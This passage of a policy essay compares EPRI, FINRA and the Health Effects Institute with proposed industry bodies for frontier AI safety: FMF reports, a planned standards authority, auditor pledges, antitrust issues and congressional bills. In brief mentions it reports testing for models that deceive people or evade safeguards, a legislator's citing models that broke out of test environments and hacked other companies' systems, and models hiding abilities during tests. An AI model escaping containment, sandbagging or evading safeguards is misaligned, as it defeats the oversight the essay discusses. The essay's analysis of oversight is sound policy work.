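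### Reports on safety frameworks

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which commits the company to certain steps before it releases a powerful model. The company picks the dangers it will test for, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the model and adds safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. It may also ask outsiders to check the work.

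The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published four technical reports in 2025, covering capability testing, types of risk and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. A fifth, on advanced cyber risks, came out in February 2026. The FMF calls the series the "most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" on putting safety frameworks into practice. The reports count as coordination because they describe how companies can do this work and do not report new experiments.

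EPRI writes guidelines too, and its 1982 water chemistry guidelines did a great deal of good, but they followed years of experiments on corroding steam generators. The NRC also reviewed many of EPRI's later guidelines, and some became binding. The FMF's reports have neither years of experiments nor a regulator's backing behind them. A member could ignore one without an executive's signature, which a utility needs to depart from the industry's rules on reactor materials.

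### A watchdog for brokers as the model

The leading developers now want a second body that would set standards and have more power than the FMF. The idea gained momentum after the US government used an export-control order in June 2026 to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government had vetted.

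Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his proposal on 14 July. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that American brokerage firms pay for. It writes rules for them, examines them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees it. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a system that would work roughly like this:

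1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above the thresholds counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer releases it openly.
2. The developer gives the body access to the model up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades its safeguards. It works with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security is involved.
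4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness.

The developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would need its own secret tests, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. The industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

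Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it as an alternative to direct government control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) nevertheless found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on the main points: outside testing before release and a single American-led system that could restrict dangerous models.

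### From a federal plan to a private one

For a few weeks the federal government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has overseen a self-regulator, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, since 2006, contrary to Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to do so. The corporation grew out of the reliability councils that utilities formed after the 1965 blackout, and Congress had to pass a statute before its rules could bind utilities by law.

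The White House plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

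OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

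SAFA would support third-party testing before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also define what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do all of it. The center's director had also resigned in July after about three months.

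The group was also discussing possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR. Some of the people under discussion had not heard from the group.

Hassabis had wanted to cover every model above the threshold. SAFA would set a threshold too, but 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA had not settled its membership rules or defined its enforcement powers. By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced its launch.

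### Arguments over self-regulation

Critics draw some of their best evidence from FINRA's own record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labeled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which benefit when brokers look bad, but it based its count on public records of complaints and violations. FINRA also has a federal agency overseeing it and the power to expel members, and SAFA as planned would have neither.

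Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to who would write the rules. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Standards that only the richest companies can afford to meet would protect those companies from competition. Hassabis's proposal to exempt models below the frontier answers part of this objection, but the objection remains strong for a company that is close to the frontier and has no say in the standards.

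Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system. But he wanted a clear, precise plan for making it mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

The most detailed advice came in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They compared a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. They noted that outsiders currently test models only when a company lets them, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. They mainly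 proposed that money from outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe, while the companies pay for shared testing equipment.

That split would keep industry funding from influencing which questions are studied, which was the strongest criticism of EPRI. It would probably cost little, because writing a standard is far cheaper than running large models through thousands of tests. Finding a long-term funder would be harder, since the federal government is the obvious candidate and has just declined to take charge.

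According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that founding another organization would solve much, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry about risk. The FMF's missing advisory board gives this doubt some support, but critics said much the same of EPRI in its first year.

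## Which of EPRI's conditions hold for AI developers

EPRI outlived its early critics under conditions unusually well suited to joint research. Its members did not compete with one another, passed their dues on to customers, and owned the machines its researchers wanted to study. A federal regulator read much of its safety work and could shut down a plant. AI developers share some of these conditions, and funding is the easiest to check.

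### Money

Members paid EPRI slightly less than $280 million in 1982, according to EPRI Journal (1983), and produced about 70 percent of the electricity that American utilities supplied. The industry took in $121.1 billion that year, according to the *Statistical yearbook of the electric-utility industry, 1982*. If members' revenue was in proportion to their output, they earned about $85 billion, and EPRI cost them about 0.33 percent of it. Prices differed between utilities, so members' share of revenue may not have been 70 percent, but any share between 60 and 80 percent would put the cost between 0.29 and 0.39 percent of their revenue.

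Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At EPRI's rate, the company would owe a pooled research body $56 million for that quarter.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic at EPRI's 1982 rate, third quarter of 2026 | $56 million |
| The same over a year, with revenue steady | $224 million |
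| A quarter of that, roughly the nuclear share of EPRI's early budget | $56 million |
| AI Safety Fund, total since 2023 | $12 million |
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF), revenue in fiscal 2025 | $3 million |

At EPRI's 1982 rate, Anthropic alone would have paid in as much as the whole AI Safety Fund in about 20 days. The nuclear share of that rate is probably a fairer comparison, because most of EPRI's 1982 budget went to other work, such as coal plants and power lines. At the nuclear share alone, Anthropic would still contribute nearly five times the fund's total every year.

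The best objection is that utilities passed their dues on to customers, while Anthropic's investors would bear the cost. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a $56 million contribution would have increased it by about a tenth. But the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, so a contribution on EPRI's scale would be very small by comparison.

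Developers also employ their own safety researchers, whereas most utilities in 1972 had little or no laboratory capacity. A small contribution to the FMF therefore doesn't necessarily mean low spending on safety. But when companies do the research in-house, each decides alone what its rivals and the public will learn.

Free riding is easier to deal with among AI developers than it was for EPRI because there are so few of them. Six companies can see immediately which of them has not paid, and each knows that its withdrawal could end the project, whereas a single utility among EPRI's 650 sponsors could leave almost unnoticed.

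### Competition

AI developers, unlike the utilities of the 1970s, sell similar products to the same people, many of whom can switch in an afternoon. When EPRI's members began to expect competition, their contributions fell by 29 percent in two years, and long-term and risky research suffered most. AI developers would be starting a pooled research body under the same conditions that nearly broke up EPRI.

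Nuclear work is still the largest thing EPRI does, even though many American reactors now sell their power in competitive markets. Reactor owners have strong reasons to share what they know about cracked metal, because an accident at one plant can close the others and a better inspection method doesn't win customers.

What happens to one AI developer has begun to affect the others in this way. OpenAI, for example, was cautious after the June 2026 freeze on Anthropic's models. When three members of the House of Representatives proposed new rules for the whole industry in November, one of them cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. But a freeze on one developer sends some of its customers to its rivals, so they have mixed feelings about preventing it.

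Competition also hinders cooperation more on some subjects than on others, because some safety research improves the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, partly to make the systems do what people want. Versions of it later helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. No company would willingly share the next such method with its rivals. Better ways to keep an agent inside a test environment, or to measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, are much closer to EPRI's valve tests, and companies could pool that work at little commercial cost.

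### Antitrust law

Competitors can also break the law by using joint safety research to agree to hold back improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint program on smog controls to delay the technology, so that none of them would have to install it before the others. The carmakers settled that year.

The antitrust risk discouraged other industries from joint research, and Congress reduced it with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for the losses they cause, instead of the usual three times those losses. EPRI had operated without this protection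 for eleven years, probably because its members competed little with one another.

A joint AI safety laboratory would fit the 1984 act well, but an agreement to slow down AI development would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do, with narrow exceptions. A 2004 amendment gave organizations that write voluntary standards a similar limit on damages, but it does not protect the companies that take part in them. That lack of protection matters for the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, especially if it adopts Demis Hassabis's idea that such a body could coordinate a slowdown.

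Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Nobody had formally agreed to a slowdown, but the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting one. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. Companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for a law. A signed agreement made inside a jointly funded body would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

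Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right that developers can do safety research together without a waiver, but Amodei has a point that an agreement to slow down may need one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

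Federal antitrust enforcers seem unlikely to be the main obstacle. The chairman of the FTC helps lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which asks competing developers to make joint commitments. But the task force's approval would not stop private plaintiffs, who brought the September case. Congress could help with part of the problem by passing a House draft from June, which would extend through 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust worries, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That would cover much of what the FMF's members have agreed to tell one another about attacks on their systems, but it would do less for warnings about biology.

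### Buyers and makers

EPRI's members bought reactors and paid for the repairs. If EPRI found that a relief valve failed to close, the utilities that owned such valves could press the manufacturer to fix them. The manufacturer would have had much less reason to pay for that test. The FMF's members make the models, so its closest nuclear counterpart would be a research institute run by Westinghouse, General Electric and the other reactor vendors.

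This overstates the difference a little, because an AI developer usually runs the models it designs and so suffers directly from some failures, as a utility did. Makers also know the most about their products. But Babcock & Wilcox failed to pass on its engineers' warning before Three Mile Island, which is a good reason for customers to have their own researchers.

On 6 August 2026 EPRI announced SAFERai.power, which will produce a common method for judging whether an AI system is safe enough for a utility to use. The American Public Power Association lists 28 founding members, mostly utilities and grid operators but also Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

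EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes a method that depends on two sets of evidence. If a utility bought an AI agent to plan which power lines to switch off for repairs, the supplier would document what the agent is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The utility would document which equipment the agent can control, how it trains its own operators and what they do when the agent is wrong. An agent that is safe while it only gives advice could be dangerous once the utility lets it open circuit breakers. The more freedom the agent has, and the worse the possible consequences, the more safeguards the utility would need. EPRI plans to publish the first version by the end of 2028 and to release the tools as open-source software.

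The project is small. Large companies pay $40,000 a year, medium ones $25,000 and small ones $15,000, for two years. Even if all 28 founding members paid the top rate, the project would receive only $1.1 million a year in fees. Each member should also contribute about 80 hours of experts' time, which for all 28 adds up to little more than one person's working year. EPRI promises that a higher fee buys no extra influence, so Microsoft has the same access as a rural cooperative.

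State regulators look favorably on it. Ann Rendahl, president of their national association, NARUC, told T&D World that such efforts can help establish good practices while keeping the public's confidence. Regulators' support matters because state commissions could let utilities charge customers for AI safety work, as they did for EPRI's research.

A larger body of this kind might include banks, hospitals and government agencies as well as utilities. Utilities were the only American customers for large power reactors, but they are a tiny part of the market for AI, so the larger body would have more bargaining power than utilities alone. If enough big customers refused to buy an AI model without a standard set of evidence, developers would have to produce that evidence.

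But customers would probably neglect the worst dangers. Utilities had a financial reason to study reactor accidents, because an accident could destroy their plants. A hospital that uses a chatbot worries about wrong diagnoses and leaked records, but has little financial reason to study whether a stranger could use the same model to make a virus. Customers might also end up paying for research that AI developers should do. EPRI Journal (1984) predicted pressure on EPRI to make up for declining research by the government and manufacturers, at a time when utilities were resisting any significant increase in dues.

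### Access to the thing being studied

EPRI could test relief valves because its members could buy them. A utility that bought a reactor owned the machine, the spare parts and the operating records.

A company that buys access to an AI model gets much less. The developer usually keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, on computers that the developer controls. Customers can send the model questions and study the answers, as virologists did when they tested OpenAI's o3. They normally can't remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, or look inside it while it runs, unless the developer agrees. Even grants from the AI Safety Fund pay only for work on versions that companies have already released.

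Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial answer. Researchers can study their internals without permission, and much of what they learn should apply to closed models built and trained in similar ways. Reactor safety researchers similarly studied core meltdowns through experiments much smaller than a reactor, which worked well for some questions and left others open. New dangers are likely to appear first in the strongest closed models, so the most important experiments need the developers' cooperation.

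A body funded by developers would have a large advantage in access to evidence, since its members could give it whatever it needed. A body funded by customers would be more independent but might be able to study only the public product. EPRI didn't face this choice, because the utilities were both the customers and the owners of the evidence.

So far the government has obtained some access to AI models through agreements that developers were free to refuse. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Developers could give the same access to a pooled research body, perhaps on terms like those between EPRI and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which share data but interpret them separately.

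### A regulator that can say no

The NRC made EPRI's safety research more credible by requiring the valve tests and judging the results. It also had its own scientists. The NRC's research program had grown to $209 million by 1981, according to the National Academies, or roughly $750 million in today's money. That was three-quarters the size of EPRI's entire 1982 program, and all of it was for nuclear regulation. CAISI has nothing comparable. A House draft bill from June would have given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

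President Trump's June order set up voluntary reviews of AI models, lasting up to 30 days, before release, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the White House has nevertheless taken control of releases through what amounts to a licensing system, without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Both descriptions of the government's power can be correct, because a company that has just watched the government freeze a rival's models will think carefully before declining a voluntary review.

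In some respects this gives officials more freedom than the NRC has, because they can act without published rules or a hearing, but it gives pooled research much less to work with. Utilities knew what a valve had to do because the NRC had published the requirement, and outsiders could read it too. When the administration was about to brief AI companies on its review framework, it would not tell reporters whether the public would ever see it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

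In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu suggested using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This seems a good idea, though they would still be checking a standard that most researchers cannot see.

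### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has also asked companies to hire their own checkers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September with four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the deadlines they accepted in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
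- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary. The companies have not agreed on a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF but are not among the six.

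The auditors will also lack proven methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including third-party audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, wrote that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

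Shared testing methods are the strongest case for an EPRI for AI. By 1981 EPRI had set up a center for nondestructive evaluation, which is finding flaws in metal without cutting it open. No utility needed its own inspection method, and all of them benefited if the regulator trusted a common one. AI auditors need similar methods, such as a way to tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test. Such a method gives no developer an advantage over the others, and each of the six companies is about to pay an auditor who could use it.

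Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator who wants the contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient. Developers could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund that assigns evaluators to companies.

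### Could a bill do what the tax proposal did?

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would give the government some of the powers the NRC has. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and let states pass stronger laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
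|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it covers models a company uses only internally as well as those it releases, and would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

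EPRI was a direct substitute for the Senate's proposed tax because both were ways to fund research. None of the AI bills centers on a research agency, so a new institute would not be a substitute for them. A developer that founded one would still have to submit its models for testing.

The bills are more like the NRC's 1979 letter on valves, which led reactor owners to share the cost of testing through EPRI. Legal duties to test models would give AI developers the same reason to share the cost of working out how to test them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues reasonably consider that delay the Act's biggest flaw, given how fast AI is advancing. But Shearon Harris had roughly the same amount of time to turn a research plan into EPRI.

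Developers have not reacted to the threat as Harris did, by offering an institution. Anthropic instead offered Congress a milder law. According to Bot Mutiny, its draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. A spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of the time and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

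A threat also has to be believable, as the proposed tax was. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", so a vague promise of new rules won't alarm them much. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and any bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. A proposal with a date attached, to tax developers' revenue and spend the money on federal safety research, would be closer to the threat that worked in 1972. At EPRI's old rate, the tax would raise more than $200 million a year from Anthropic alone.

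Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law explains why some would rather leave much of the work to private experts, in an abstract reproduced in the Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The reasons are that the government has less expertise than the developers, writes rules slowly, and has institutions poorly suited to research on the scale that AI safety needs. Frazier also warns that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in known ways and faces constitutional barriers. The constitutional problem arises when Congress gives private bodies power over other companies, so it mostly affects standards authorities. A research institute that only publishes findings, as EPRI does, would largely avoid it.

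### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute is a model for taking industry's money without leaving industry in charge. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers set it up in 1980 to study how vehicle pollution affects health, and agreed to split the cost equally. Neither side trusted the other's research. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal.

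The institute separates choosing studies from reviewing them, jobs that EPRI tends to combine. A research committee chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with each study. The institute publishes negative results as well as positive ones and does not recommend regulations. Scientists with ties to neither sponsor can therefore judge whether a finding holds, even if the finding is inconvenient for either sponsor.

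The Health Effects Institute's best-known project dealt with a problem much like that of closed models. In 1997 the EPA set limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two studies that linked them to early deaths. One had followed about 8,000 people in six cities, and the other more than 500,000 across the country. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard, which had run the six-city study, asked the institute to reanalyze the data. A team under Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician, got access to the private records, checked them and analyzed them in many other ways. In 2000 it reported that the original findings largely held up. The institute confirmed this evidence against carmakers even though they provided part of its funding, and it did so without making the records public.

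The institute has also corrected research it funded. In 2002, scientists at Johns Hopkins University found that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of how many deaths followed days of high particle pollution. The institute published the new analysis, which cut the estimate roughly in half.

CAISI and the developers could each pay half the cost of an AI version, which could have a similar pair of committees and legal access to closed models under confidentiality rules. If CAISI put in the $100 million a year that the House draft proposed, each of the FMF's six members would owe about $17 million a year to match it, which is less than Anthropic's revenue in a day.

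The US government may not be a good counterweight to AI developers. The EPA and the carmakers wanted different answers, so each had a reason to watch the other. But the US government buys AI for its armed forces and spy agencies and wants American developers to stay ahead of China's, so it may often want the same answer as the companies. Philanthropists already help pay for the AI Safety Fund, and the institute's founders would do well to give people like them some board seats.
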